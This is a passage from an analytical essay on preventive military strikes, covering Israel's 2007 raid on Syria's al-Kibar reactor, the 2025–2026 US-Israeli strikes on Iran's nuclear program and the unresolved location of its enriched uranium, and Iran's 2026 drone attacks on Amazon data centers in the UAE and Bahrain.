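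Others might also have struck back. Oleson cites reports that the Mossad believed Imad Mughniyah, who ran Hezbollah's operations abroad, was planning to avenge the raid by attacking an Israeli embassy. A car bomb killed Mughniyah in Damascus in February 2008, and press reports attributed it to the Mossad and the CIA. That August, snipers killed General Suleiman at his weekend house, which Makovsky attributes to Israel. If these reports are right, Israel avoided a war partly by keeping quiet and partly by killing people who might have retaliated in other ways.

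The method also depended on Syria's own secrecy. Assad had lied about his reactor and could keep lying about it after Israel destroyed it. Saddam had no secret to protect by denying the strike on Osirak, because that reactor was public knowledge.

### The muted reaction abroad

The Security Council condemned the Osirak raid within two weeks. It passed no resolution after the 2007 raid, and when the United States eventually commented, a senior official said that it understood Israel's action. Secrecy explains much of the milder response. Israel did not claim responsibility, and Syria, which had the most reason to complain, insisted that there had been no reactor. By the time the evidence came out, the raid was no longer recent, and the evidence mostly concerned what Syria and North Korea had done wrong.

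Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, was an exception. Crail reports that he criticized the United States for withholding the evidence from his inspectors, and Israel for bombing the site before they could check it. His agency had asked in October 2007 for any information about a secret Syrian facility and had received none until the day of the briefing. Israel and the United States had reason to think Assad would have kept inspectors out until the reactor was running. But because they never asked for an inspection, the IAEA needed many years to establish what it could have learned in a day by visiting the intact building.

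### What Syria buried and what inspectors found

The Syrians began removing evidence within days. They worked mostly at night or under tarpaulins, and on October 10, 2007, they blew up what was left of the building. The blast made the Americans more certain, because it stripped away the light outer structure and let satellites see the reinforced concrete around the reactor and its heat exchangers. By the end of the month the Syrians had covered the ruins with earth. They later put up a new metal building on top and began connecting the cooling system to a water treatment plant.

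Syria let IAEA inspectors visit the site for one day in June 2008. They found particles of processed uranium, which Syria said came from Israeli munitions. The following year the inspectors also reported traces of graphite. Syria refused to let them see three other sites they suspected were connected to the reactor. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. The agency's board found that Syria had broken its safeguards obligations and referred the case to the Security Council.

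The investigation then made little progress until 2024, Assad's last year in power, when he let inspectors take samples at the three related locations. At one, they found many particles of processed natural uranium. According to Arms Control Today (2025), some were of a kind left by converting uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step in making fuel. The IAEA drew no conclusion at that point, and the new Syrian government said it could not explain the particles.

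Axios' *U.S. brokers secret deal on clandestine Syrian nuclear site* (2026) describes the most important discovery, a hidden store known as Site 99 where the Assad government had kept material from the al-Kibar project. Israel knew about the store and bombed its entrances soon after Assad fell to keep people out. Israeli officials said they later threatened to bomb it again. In the summer of 2026 they detected movement nearby and suspected that the new government was trying to reach the material, perhaps with Turkish help. The Americans asked Israel to hold off and brought in the IAEA. Syrian officials said they had not known what was there.

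On July 17 Syria declared a previously unknown nuclear site to the agency, apparently the same one. When Grossi's team went in the following month, they had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach scattered boxes containing about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Of this, 55 tonnes were in fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste (Murphy 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). At al-Kibar, excavation uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor.

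On September 9, 2026, the IAEA's board ended its finding against Syria by consensus. The material is staying in Syria under the agency's seals and cameras. Inspectors are still waiting for some sample results, and the British government has asked for an explanation of where the uranium came from (Farrey, 2026, *UK Statement to the September 2026 IAEA Board of Governors*).

The 2007 strike, like the one on Osirak, destroyed a reactor and left its fuel behind. Syria's fuel was natural uranium, which is less dangerous than Iraq's highly enriched uranium. But outsiders had no control over it for almost 19 years, including during a civil war. Bombing the entrances to the store made the fuel harder to reach but didn't reveal how much was inside. Inspectors could account for the material only after a cooperative government let them in.

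### Why Syria did not rebuild

No evidence has emerged that Syria tried to build another reactor. For many years this was only weak evidence that it hadn't, because foreign intelligence services had missed the first reactor until it was nearly finished. The case is stronger now that a government with no reason to protect Assad has opened its sites to inspectors, who have reported a fuel plant and storage sites from the old project but no second reactor. Axios describes the sites that survived the strike as mostly inactive.

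The civil war is the easiest explanation for the years after 2011, when Assad was fighting to survive and could hardly have built a reactor in the eastern desert. But it does not explain why no work is known from the more than three years between the strike and the uprising. That period is too short to prove that Assad had given up, since al-Kibar took about six years to build. Saddam, however, ordered a new program within three months of losing Osirak.

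The strike clearly mattered, because it destroyed years of work and showed Assad that Israel could find and hit his most closely guarded project. If Israel did send the warning through Turkey, he also knew what to expect from a second attempt. Yet Iraq had received much the same lesson in 1981 and responded by hiding its program better. Assad had already hidden his about as well as anyone could, so he had less room to improve.

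The loss of foreign help is probably the main reason the two countries responded differently. Saddam had scientists who could work on enrichment for a decade with some outside assistance. Assad had bought a copy of a North Korean reactor, which the INSS paper counts among the "turnkey" projects that let a country without the necessary skills obtain a nuclear capability. To start again, he would have needed North Korea to sell him another while the United States, Israel and the IAEA were watching for it. He also lost the man who had run the project when Suleiman died.

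This explanation has weaknesses. American officials said in 2008 that North Korea was still helping Syria with missiles, so the relationship had survived. Lewis wondered whether outsiders were underestimating what the Syrians could do on their own. The discovery that they had made fuel in Syria gives him some support, although North Koreans may have helped with that too. Assad also kept the fuel, perhaps to preserve the option of another reactor, or perhaps because he had no safe way to dispose of 73 tonnes of incriminating material.

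The effect of the strike is also hard to separate from the loss of North Korean help, because the strike and the disclosure that followed made that help much harder to get. Most likely, the bombing stopped a program that Syria could not restart alone, and the civil war then removed any chance of trying later. Without the strike, a reactor that started up at the end of 2007 would have been running for about three years when the war began. Brookings counts the reactor's absence from that war as one of the raid's benefits, though Olmert's cabinet could not have planned for it.

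## Iran, 2025–2026: strikes on a dispersed and known program

Iraq and Syria each depended on a single foreign-designed reactor, which Israel destroyed in one raid. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists 22 nuclear facilities that Iran had declared, in eight places. Iran was enriching uranium, could make its own centrifuges, and had built its Fordow plant inside a mountain. Inspectors had visited the main plants for years, so Israel already knew about the program and had to decide when it had become intolerable and whether bombing could stop it.

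Iran also had a stockpile of enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that it held almost 9.9 tonnes on June 13, 2025, the day Israel attacked, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. Weapons usually need about 90 percent, but going from 60 to 90 percent takes little further work. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 60 percent contains about two for every three, so Iran had already removed nearly all the uranium-238 it needed to remove. By the IAEA's standard, the 60 percent material would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. That material contained about 24 times as much uranium-235 as the French fuel Iraq held in 1981.

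Unlike a reactor, an enrichment plant does not have to be bombed before it starts up. Centrifuges do not create fission products, so bombing a working plant can leak toxic uranium gas but cannot cause the kind of fallout Israel's leaders feared at Osirak and al-Kibar. Israel therefore needed another reason to act in June 2025 rather than a year earlier or later.

### What Israel said it knew in June 2025

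In *Operation Rising Lion*, his June 13 announcement of the attack, Netanyahu (2025) said that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs and had recently taken unprecedented steps to turn it into weapons. The Israeli military said the same day that Iran was nearing the "point of no return." According to AFP's *Israel army says had intel Iran nuclear programme nearing* (2025), the military reasoned that with thousands of kilograms of enriched uranium and several fortified underground plants, Iran could reach weapons grade and have a bomb within a short time.

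An Israeli military official went further that month, telling TPS-IL, an Israeli news agency, that Iranian scientists were secretly developing every component of a weapon, including the explosives and the neutron source that starts the chain reaction. He also said Iran had enough material for 15 bombs "within days." Netanyahu's figure of nine is close to the IAEA's ten. To reach 15, Iran would have had to use less-enriched uranium as well, or put less material in each bomb than the IAEA assumes.

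Outsiders could check the claims about uranium much more easily than the claims about weapons work. Monash Lens' *Israel’s attack on Iran* (2025), a university commentary published on June 16, reports that Israel had intercepted proof of trigger components and successful experiments, but Israel did not publish it. According to The Economist's *Inside the spy dossier that led Israel to war*, the evidence persuaded Israel's security establishment to support an attack. In 1981, by contrast, the heads of the Mossad and military intelligence had both opposed striking Osirak. Protothema's *What the secret Nuclear Dossier contains that led Israel to strike Iran* (2025) noted on June 19 that the Americans were less convinced by the evidence.

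In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that American agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. By the end of the Biden administration in January 2025, however, American officials believed Iran was looking into a crude weapon, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*, which summarizes a New York Times report from July 2026.

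The IAEA's board ruled on June 12, the day before the attack, that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement. It cited Iran's repeated failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites, and found that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted. A few days into the war, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

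*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026), a scholarly article about Iran's choices between October 2023 and January 2025, concludes that Iran's leaders decided against rushing to build a bomb. Instead, they quietly advanced the work on weaponization to move gradually closer to one, while trying to lower tensions abroad. If so, Israel may have seen real weapons research while the Americans were right that nobody had ordered a weapon. In that case, the two governments disagreed mainly about whether to wait for the order. Waiting was risky for Israel because it might not detect the order and Iran needed little time to carry out the enrichment, but attacking was also risky, since the order might never have come.

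Israel's ambassador Daniel Meron told the Conference on Disarmament that the danger was "existential and imminent" (*Statement by Ambassador Daniel Meron*). Israeli officials said Iran could soon build nuclear weapons, but they did not allege that it was about to use one. The strike was therefore preventive by the usual definitions, though Israel's leaders believed they had much less time than Begin had in 1981.

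Israel also had reasons for the timing of its attack that had little to do with Iran's nuclear progress. Monash Lens writes of an "operational window." Israel had damaged Iran's air defenses in October 2024 and had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese ally that might have retaliated on Iran's behalf. Both advantages would fade as Iran and Hezbollah recovered.

The attack also stopped an inspection. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts that Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on June 12. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but the bombing began that day and the visit never took place. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was.

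### Twelve days of bombing

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026) calls the June campaign Israel's most complex and ambitious air offensive. About 200 aircraft took part in the opening wave. Israel attacked missile forces, air defenses, commanders and nuclear scientists as well as nuclear sites. The attacks lasted until June 24, and Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in return.

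On June 22 the United States joined the strikes, mainly because only the US Air Force had a bomb that might reach the halls at Fordow. Seven B-2 bombers dropped 12 GBU-57 "bunker busters" on Fordow and two on Natanz, Iran's largest enrichment site. Each bomb weighed 30,000 pounds, and together the 14 weighed about 13 times as much as the 16 bombs Israel dropped in the Osirak raid. A submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Trump ordered the attack although US intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Bush had refused to bomb al-Kibar without a firmer finding that it was for weapons.

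The IAEA assesses that the June attacks affected seven declared facilities that held nuclear material, along with an unfinished reactor at Khondab, near Arak. Thirteen other facilities were not affected. The remaining one is the new Isfahan plant, which Iran said in February 2026 had also been attacked, without giving details.

### Months, years or decades

On the evening of the American strikes, Trump said that Iran's main enrichment plants had been "completely and totally obliterated." Three days later, a leaked assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had delayed the program by a few months. *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt* (Croucher, 2026) traces how the official estimate then changed almost daily. The table includes the main American estimates.

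| Who made the estimate, and when | Setback | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked June 24, 2025 | A few months | Preliminary assessment, labeled low confidence |
| President Trump, June 25, 2025 | Decades | He called the early intelligence "very inconclusive" |
| CIA director John Ratcliffe, June 25, 2025 | Years to rebuild several key facilities | New intelligence from a source he called reliable |
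| Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, June 26, 2025 | Years | Statements by the CIA, Israeli officials and others |
| Pentagon spokesman, July 2, 2025 | One to two years | Assessments within the Defense Department |
| US intelligence officials, reported July 24, 2026 | Perhaps six months, if Iran had started repairs at once | Intelligence assessments described to The New York Times |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Grossi said at the end of June 2025 that Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months. Ratcliffe was talking about rebuilding the plants Iran had lost. Both could be right, since a state that already has uranium enriched to 60 percent can bring it to weapons grade with far less capacity than Iran's old plants had.

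The estimates also depend on what Iran would choose to do. The six-month figure is based on Iran starting repairs immediately, but the same officials said it did not. Iran has had no known enrichment for much longer than the few months the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated. Fear of another attack may have kept Iran from rebuilding, so the longer delay does not show that the agency misjudged the damage. The cause of the delay matters to an attacker because, unlike physical damage, fear delays a program only as long as the threat of another strike is credible.

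No one who made these estimates could look inside the underground halls, and Hegseth told skeptics to "get a big shovel." Israel had an eyewitness report from Osirak within hours, and satellite images showed the ruins at al-Kibar. At Fordow, the images showed only holes in a mountainside.

### Losing track of the uranium

The IAEA had a good count of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent until the attack. It had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms and estimated the rest from Iran's operating records. It stopped inspections on June 13, 2025, and withdrew its inspectors from Iran by the end of the month.

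On July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections of every declared facility, including the bombed ones. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November 19 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but none of the bombed ones. The next day the agency's board demanded a full account of the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

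Iran told the agency on February 2, 2026, that continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable." The legal argument is weak, because the safeguards agreement has no clause that lets Iran suspend it. But Iran had a practical reason to be cautious, since whatever it told inspectors about where its uranium was could help Israel and the United States choose their next targets.

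On February 6 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The images could not show what the vehicles carried. Most of the 60 percent uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), so Iran could move it without heavy equipment if it could get into the tunnels.

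Ynet also reported in August 2026 that the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimates that 265 to 287 kilograms of the stockpile are at Isfahan, up to 80 are at Fordow, and the rest is at Natanz. If Fordow holds 80, that would leave roughly 75 to 95 kilograms at Natanz. US intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach the Isfahan material through a narrow opening, although the site is under constant surveillance.

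These figures are educated guesses about containers that no inspector has seen since June 2025. By the IAEA's measure, about 44 kilograms of the 60 percent uranium is enough for one weapon, so an estimate that correctly located 90 percent of the stockpile could still miss enough for a weapon. The institute's range for Isfahan alone spans 22 kilograms, half the amount needed for one weapon, and its unconfirmed figure for Fordow is almost enough for two.

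On November 18, 2026, Grossi said that the IAEA did not know where the material was and that Iran was now making the inspectors' return depend on a wider deal, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026). The next day the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said inspectors had no technical reason to stay away from the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) also reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter took place at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

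Iran's uranium is more worrying than the fuel that survived Israel's two earlier strikes, because it is both unaccounted for and close to weapons grade. Iraq's fuel stayed under safeguards, and Syria's was only natural uranium.

### The second attack and its nuclear grounds

American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on February 17 and 26, 2026, with Grossi advising on how to verify a deal. On February 28, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing Khamenei. His son Mojtaba, who was injured in the same strike, succeeded him.

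Officials gave many reasons for the war, including Iran's missiles, its support for armed groups abroad and its killing of protesters in January. They made two main claims about the nuclear program. Trump had told Congress earlier in February that Iran had restarted it, and Netanyahu said after the attack that Iran had been trying to put nuclear and missile production so deep under a mountain that American B-2 bombers could not reach it. According to United with Israel, a pro-Israel advocacy site, Netanyahu also said Israel had killed eight more senior scientists who were working on the weapon itself.

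Trump's claim fits poorly with the later assessment of his own intelligence agencies. According to The Jerusalem Post's July 2026 summary, they found that Iran had made no move to restart enrichment or weapons development, though it was taking steps to preserve what was left. Netanyahu's argument is more consistent with the evidence, since Iran was working on a deep site, but it extends the Begin Doctrine considerably. Israel struck in 1981 and 2007 because a reactor was about to start, whereas on Netanyahu's account it struck in 2026 because Iran was about to move its program out of range.

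The new attacks did less visible damage to nuclear plants than those of 2025, perhaps because the main plants were already wrecked. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz by early March, and severe damage to the heavy water plant at Khondab later that month. Iran also reported several attacks on the Bushehr power plant site, and the IAEA saw from satellite images that a structure about 350 metres from the reactor had been hit. Bushehr is a working power reactor. Israel had struck Osirak in 1981 and al-Kibar in 2007 before they started up, to avoid having to attack a working reactor.

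Neither Iraq nor Syria went to war in response to Israel's raids. In 2026 Iran attacked American bases and Gulf states, including data centers there, and blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which set off a worldwide fuel crisis. Ceasefires in April and June did not hold, and the conflict had not ended by early December. The US Defense Department put its own spending on the war at $48.3 billion as of November. Only part of that cost came from attacking the nuclear program, since the United States and Israel also set out to destroy Iran's missiles and kill its leaders. Still, a government planning a single raid on a capable enemy now has to consider that it could lead to a wider war.

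### Pickaxe Mountain

Netanyahu probably had in mind Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex in granite near Natanz. Croucher reported in November 2026 that Israel and the United States believe Iran moved thousands of centrifuges there after the June 2025 strikes. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has watched the site by satellite for six years and can neither confirm nor rule out the move. No inspector has been inside. Iran's president has said that satellite images cannot show what the site is for and has called for inspectors to verify it, but his government does not let them in.

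*What a US nuclear strike on Iran's Pickaxe Mountain could look like* (Cook, 2026) points out that the United States did not strike the mountain in June 2025 or in the months of attacks that began in February 2026. Depth is one likely reason. The Institute for Science and International Security puts the halls at least 100 metres down, and the GBU-57 bomb reportedly penetrates about 60 metres. Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute think the Air Force would probably have to hit the same point several times to reach such depths. It could collapse the entrances instead, but Iran would start digging them out almost immediately unless the aircraft came back.

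The attackers also know less about Pickaxe Mountain than they did about Fordow, which American specialists had studied for more than 15 years and had watched Iran dig. No plans of Pickaxe Mountain have become public, although the American and Israeli governments may know more than they say. Iran appears to have responded to the bombing much as Iraq did after 1981, by putting its surviving equipment where its enemies would have the most trouble finding or reaching it. Unlike Iraq, Iran has done so under close observation, so its enemies know that Pickaxe Mountain is a likely location.

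Both sides have been preparing for another strike. On July 21, 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says U.S. will bomb Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) contrasted Trump's new threat with his insistence a year earlier that "obliteration" was an accurate term. That week Iran was moving ground troops to protect a fortified nuclear site from a possible Israeli commando raid, according to Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026). By September a Pentagon agency had hurried to test munitions that might reach deeper than the GBU-57, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026). In early November Trump said an attack on Pickaxe Mountain would be "not a big deal" and might take an hour.

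Dropping the bombs might take only an hour, but finding out what they had achieved would take much longer. The Center for Strategic and International Studies calls bombing Iran every few months unsustainable. A task force of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a hawkish Washington group, would not require the mountain site to be destroyed. It would accept a site that was unusable and inaccessible, or one that intelligence services were watching well enough. This aim is more realistic, but it commits the attacker to constant surveillance and to striking again whenever it detects activity there.

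### Less capability, more motive?

The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was then known to be operating. Iranian officials said later that year that the damage had ended enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, and American intelligence saw no restart as of July 2026. Israel has also killed many of the people who knew how to build a weapon. Iran has no bomb, and for at least a year it has apparently not been making material for one. This evidence supports a more modest claim than Netanyahu's declaration of June 24, 2025, in *Historic Victory Achieved in 12 Days of Operation Rising Lion*, that Israel had removed "the threat of annihilation by nuclear weapons." His claim is hard to accept as stated because a second attack followed eight months later.

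Critics reply that the strikes left Iran with the uranium and much of the expertise, and gave it a stronger reason to build a weapon. "The capability is largely still there," Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations told The New York Times in the summer of 2026. US intelligence agencies believe that Mojtaba Khamenei is more interested in a nuclear weapon than his father was, and that the killing of his father strengthened Iran's nuclear ambitions. They think he wants a thermonuclear warhead for a long-range missile, which would be far harder to build than the crude device Iran was looking into before. Officials who had long argued that only a bomb would deter Israel and the United States may now have more influence.

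The evidence about the new leader is weaker than it sounds, because much of it dates from before the war and he has since been in hiding, with limited contact with other officials. If he already wanted a weapon in 2025, the war did not give him the idea, but it did put him in charge in place of a ruler who had stopped short of ordering a bomb for more than twenty years. Because the attackers killed that ruler, they bear some responsibility for his successor's views.

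Other governments could also draw opposite lessons from Iran's experience. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* finds that from 2023 to 2025 Iran became less secure as it got closer to a bomb, and that being close did not deter a major attack. One government might conclude that it should stay well away from the threshold, and another that it should cross it quickly and in secret.

For now, the evidence of delay is stronger than the evidence that Iran has decided to build a weapon. But such a decision would matter far more in Iran than it did in Iraq in 1981, because Saddam was starting almost from nothing. Iran would need to recover some cylinders of enriched uranium, run a fairly small number of centrifuges for a few weeks and finish a weapon design on which it has already worked. How long the design would take is uncertain, especially after the deaths of so many scientists. The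 time needed to rebuild Natanz and Fordow is a poor guide to how quickly Iran could build a weapon by this shorter route, and since June 2025 no inspector has been able to detect whether Iran is taking it.

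## Iran's attacks on Gulf data centers, March 2026

On the afternoon of March 1, 2026, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, a data center in the United Arab Emirates caught fire. It belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. In its public status log, AWS (2026) first reported a "localized power issue" and, a few hours later, "objects that struck the data center, creating sparks and fire." About 36 hours after the first hit, it announced that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE. Another drone had struck near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. In the announcement, AWS blamed the conflict in the region but did not mention Iran.

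### The strikes and Iran's reasons

The drone in Bahrain missed, but Iran's Fars News Agency said on Telegram that the facility was a deliberate target (Fortune, 2026). The timing fits that claim, since Amazon posted its first notices of trouble in Bahrain and at the second UAE facility three minutes apart on the morning of March 2.

Fars said the aim was to identify the role such centers played in supporting the enemy's military, though it is unclear how bombing them would reveal this. The US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence functions. This does not show that any of that work ran in the Gulf, and the military did not say whether the strikes had affected it.

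Iran kept attacking Bahrain, and on March 24 Amazon confirmed a new disruption there after drone attacks, according to Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). On April 1 Iran struck an Amazon facility in the country again, and Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). In July Iran hit two sites there in three strikes, and ICT Business reported that European satellite images showed damage at both. Iranian state media said one July attack used cruise missiles, according to Tom's Hardware. There is no reliable count of the strikes, partly because Amazon declined to comment on individual ones.

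The Revolutionary Guards, who claimed the attacks, gave different reasons at different times. Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* quotes a statement that presented one strike as punishment for assassinations and threatened American technology companies with worse if the killings continued. According to NDTV, the Guards said in July that the data center played a major role in supplying information to the American army. State media also described a July strike as a response to the American bombing of a nuclear power plant that Iran was building.

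The Guards twice announced that they had "destroyed" an Amazon data center in Bahrain, but the satellite images support only the claim that it was damaged. By July, Amazon's Bahrain service had already been unavailable to customers for more than two months, so the July strikes could not have interrupted it.

### From a power cut to lost data

Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power and network connections, so that a fire in one zone should leave the others running. The UAE region had three zones. When the first lost power on March 1, the region's main storage service kept working because Amazon had designed it to survive the complete loss of any one zone. Customers who had spread their applications across zones saw little effect.

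The second hit, about 17 hours later, did far more harm. The storage service and a widely used database service began to fail. Customers could not start new servers anywhere in the region, even in the undamaged zone. Fortune reported outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software. Red Hat, a software company that runs a service on Amazon's cloud, told its customers to recover from backups in other regions, ideally in Europe (*AWS Outage*, 2026).

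| Date in 2026 | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | First zone hit; Amazon expects recovery to take "multiple hours" | Working normally |
| March 2 | Second zone hit; recovery to take "at least a day" | First zone damaged; recovery to take "at least a day" |
| March 3 | Customers can read newly stored files, but often not older ones | Power still off in the damaged zone |
| April 30 | Unable to support customers reliably; repairs to take "several months" | Unavailable after the loss of a second zone; repairs to take "several months" |
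| September 15 | No access to data held only in the first zone; work continues on the other two | No access to data held only in this region; next update in early 2027 |
| Mid-November | Still disrupted | Still disrupted |

On March 1, while only one zone was down, Amazon advised customers to move to the other zones in the UAE or to another region. That advice makes sense after an accident, because a fire in one building does not make a fire in another much more likely, but an enemy who has attacked one building may well attack the next. Another UAE zone went down the next day, disrupting customers who had moved there. By March 2 Amazon was telling customers to leave the region altogether and suggesting the United States, Europe or Asia.

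Warning time made a large difference. Customers in Bahrain had about a month between losing the first zone and losing the second, and Amazon says most of them moved out in that time. Customers in the UAE had less than a day, but they could still copy out some of their data after the second hit.

By March 3 Amazon's engineers had changed the storage software so that customers could save new files and read them back, though two of the three zones were still badly impaired. This change could not bring back older files, which depended on equipment in the damaged buildings. Six months later, customers with a copy in Europe might have been working normally for months, while those who had kept everything in the first UAE zone had lost it. Both regions suffered serious damage in two zones, but Bahrain was the only one where Amazon gave up on all the data held solely in the region. It said the damage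 there "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand."

Amazon's account has gaps. After March 3 the company sent updates privately to affected customers, and its public log has no entry for the next eight weeks, when Bahrain lost its second zone. The third UAE zone was working normally in March, but in September Amazon listed it among the affected zones without explaining what had happened to it.

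Amazon says that "most customers" have resumed work in other regions, but it has not disclosed the percentage, the amount of data customers lost, the number of servers the strikes destroyed or the cost of repairs. The effect on the company was too small to show in its sales. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the cloud division took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a record annual rate of $169 billion, even though it had suspended relevant billing in both regions.

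### Retaliation against cloud sites

Iran's attacks were wartime strikes on commercial cloud sites, made while Iran was itself under attack, rather than a preventive strike on an AI program. Every reason Iran gave concerned what its enemies were already doing to it, not an AI system that someone might build later.

There is also no public evidence that the strikes stopped the training of a frontier model, one at the leading edge of the field. Amazon lists well over 100 services as disrupted in the UAE, including two that customers use to build or run AI models, so some customers may have lost smaller AI projects. But Iran complained about the military's current use of the data centers, and the military could run a copy of any finished model it used there somewhere else.

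Data centers were a small part of Iran's campaign. *The Gulf's critical infrastructure presents a lasting vulnerability for Iran to exploit* (2026), by the conflict-tracking nonprofit ACLED, counts at least 172 attacks by Iran and its allies on non-military sites in the Gulf states between February 28 and July 30. Of these, 83 were on energy facilities and 47 on airports and ports. Another 32 were on a group of sites that includes data centers, factories, financial centers and tower blocks, so fewer than 32 were on data centers. ACLED thinks Iran was trying to put economic pressure on the Gulf states, which would explain the choice of targets at least as well as the military reasons Iran gave.

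Even so, the attacks set their own precedent. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, calls them the first deliberate physical attack on privately owned data centers in military history. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026), citing The Guardian, says they were "perhaps" the first. Iran also published a list of American technology companies in the region that it considered "legitimate targets." According to Small Wars Journal's *The Iran War* (2026), the list included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Palantir and IBM as well as Amazon. Dawn reports that Iran argued the companies' facilities, though civilian, were "functional extensions of adversarial power."

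That argument has some force where a military does run its operations from a commercial site. But the same buildings mainly serve banks, hospitals and other civilian users, and the known effects of the March strikes fell on those users. Balents concludes that keeping military and commercial work in the same facility, once a way to save money, has become a liability.

The war may have slowed AI more by reducing the supply of helium, which chip factories need, than by damaging data centers. According to the April Small Wars Journal article, Iran's strikes on Qatar and the disruption of shipping had cut off Qatari helium. The article put Qatar's share of world production at 38 percent. It predicted a shortage but did not measure one, and a shortage would hurt both Chinese and American chip buyers.

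### What has changed since

Dawn describes large data centers as unprotected and easy to detect because of their size. They are also hard to shield once an enemy has decided to attack. Of the 172 attacks in ACLED's count, 122 caused damage and defenders intercepted 49, or 28 percent. The true interception rate may be higher, because it is hard to tell what a missile was aimed at if it came down far from any target. But ACLED also says that interceptor stocks have fallen during the war, and that the United States has reportedly let through some projectiles that did not threaten its own forces. Data centers have to compete for protection with military bases, refineries, airports and drinking water plants.

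The clearest change is in backup plans. Many customers who had relied on several zones within one region now keep their data and applications in other regions, because Amazon urged them to and because those who stayed in Bahrain lost access to theirs. This is a problem for governments and banks that must keep certain data inside their own country. Amazon told customers to consider such rules when choosing a new region, but it could not offer them a second region in Bahrain or the UAE.

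Changes in siting are less certain. The Guards claimed in one statement that Amazon was preparing to leave the Gulf. In September Amazon said it remained committed to customers in both countries and was replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE, but it gave no completion date. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report from the same month, says the UAE is considering underground data centers. Iraq considered the same idea for its nuclear plants after the Osirak raid and found it too expensive. An underground data center would still need power and cooling, so moving the chips underground would not protect everything they depend on.

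The war may also have affected where companies put future AI computing. In May 2025 OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of a planned 5-gigawatt data center complex in the UAE, or about 1 gigawatt. By September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, it had not signed a lease. The delay could have other causes, and ten months of it passed before the first drone strike.

Balents describes several measures in the United States. The Pentagon's next cloud contract is meant to spread computing across many places, including ones under attack, so that the military does not depend on a few fixed facilities. Amazon and the defense company Anduril jointly offer a tactical data center for similar purposes. A new Pentagon committee on AI, whose work includes risks to infrastructure, will report to Congress by January 2027. Some of this work predates the Gulf strikes, since Congress created the committee in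 a law passed in December 2025 and the Pentagon published its AI strategy in January 2026.

Air defense has changed least. Balents wants the US government to extend Golden Dome, its planned missile defense system, to AI data centers, but wrote in August that the Pentagon had not yet done so. She is concerned about data centers in the United States as well as the Gulf, because more than 300 are clustered in northern Virginia, a short drive from the Pentagon.

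So far the UAE has gained more from diplomacy than from new defenses. It restored flights and trade with Iran after the April ceasefire, and ACLED recorded no Iranian attacks on non-military sites in the UAE between the US–Iran memorandum of June 17 and the end of July. Bahrain stayed hostile to Iran and carried out its own attacks in early July, and its data centers were hit again later that month. ACLED expects the UAE's relative safety to end if Iran's infrastructure comes under heavy attack.

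## Proposals to stop a rival's AI program by force

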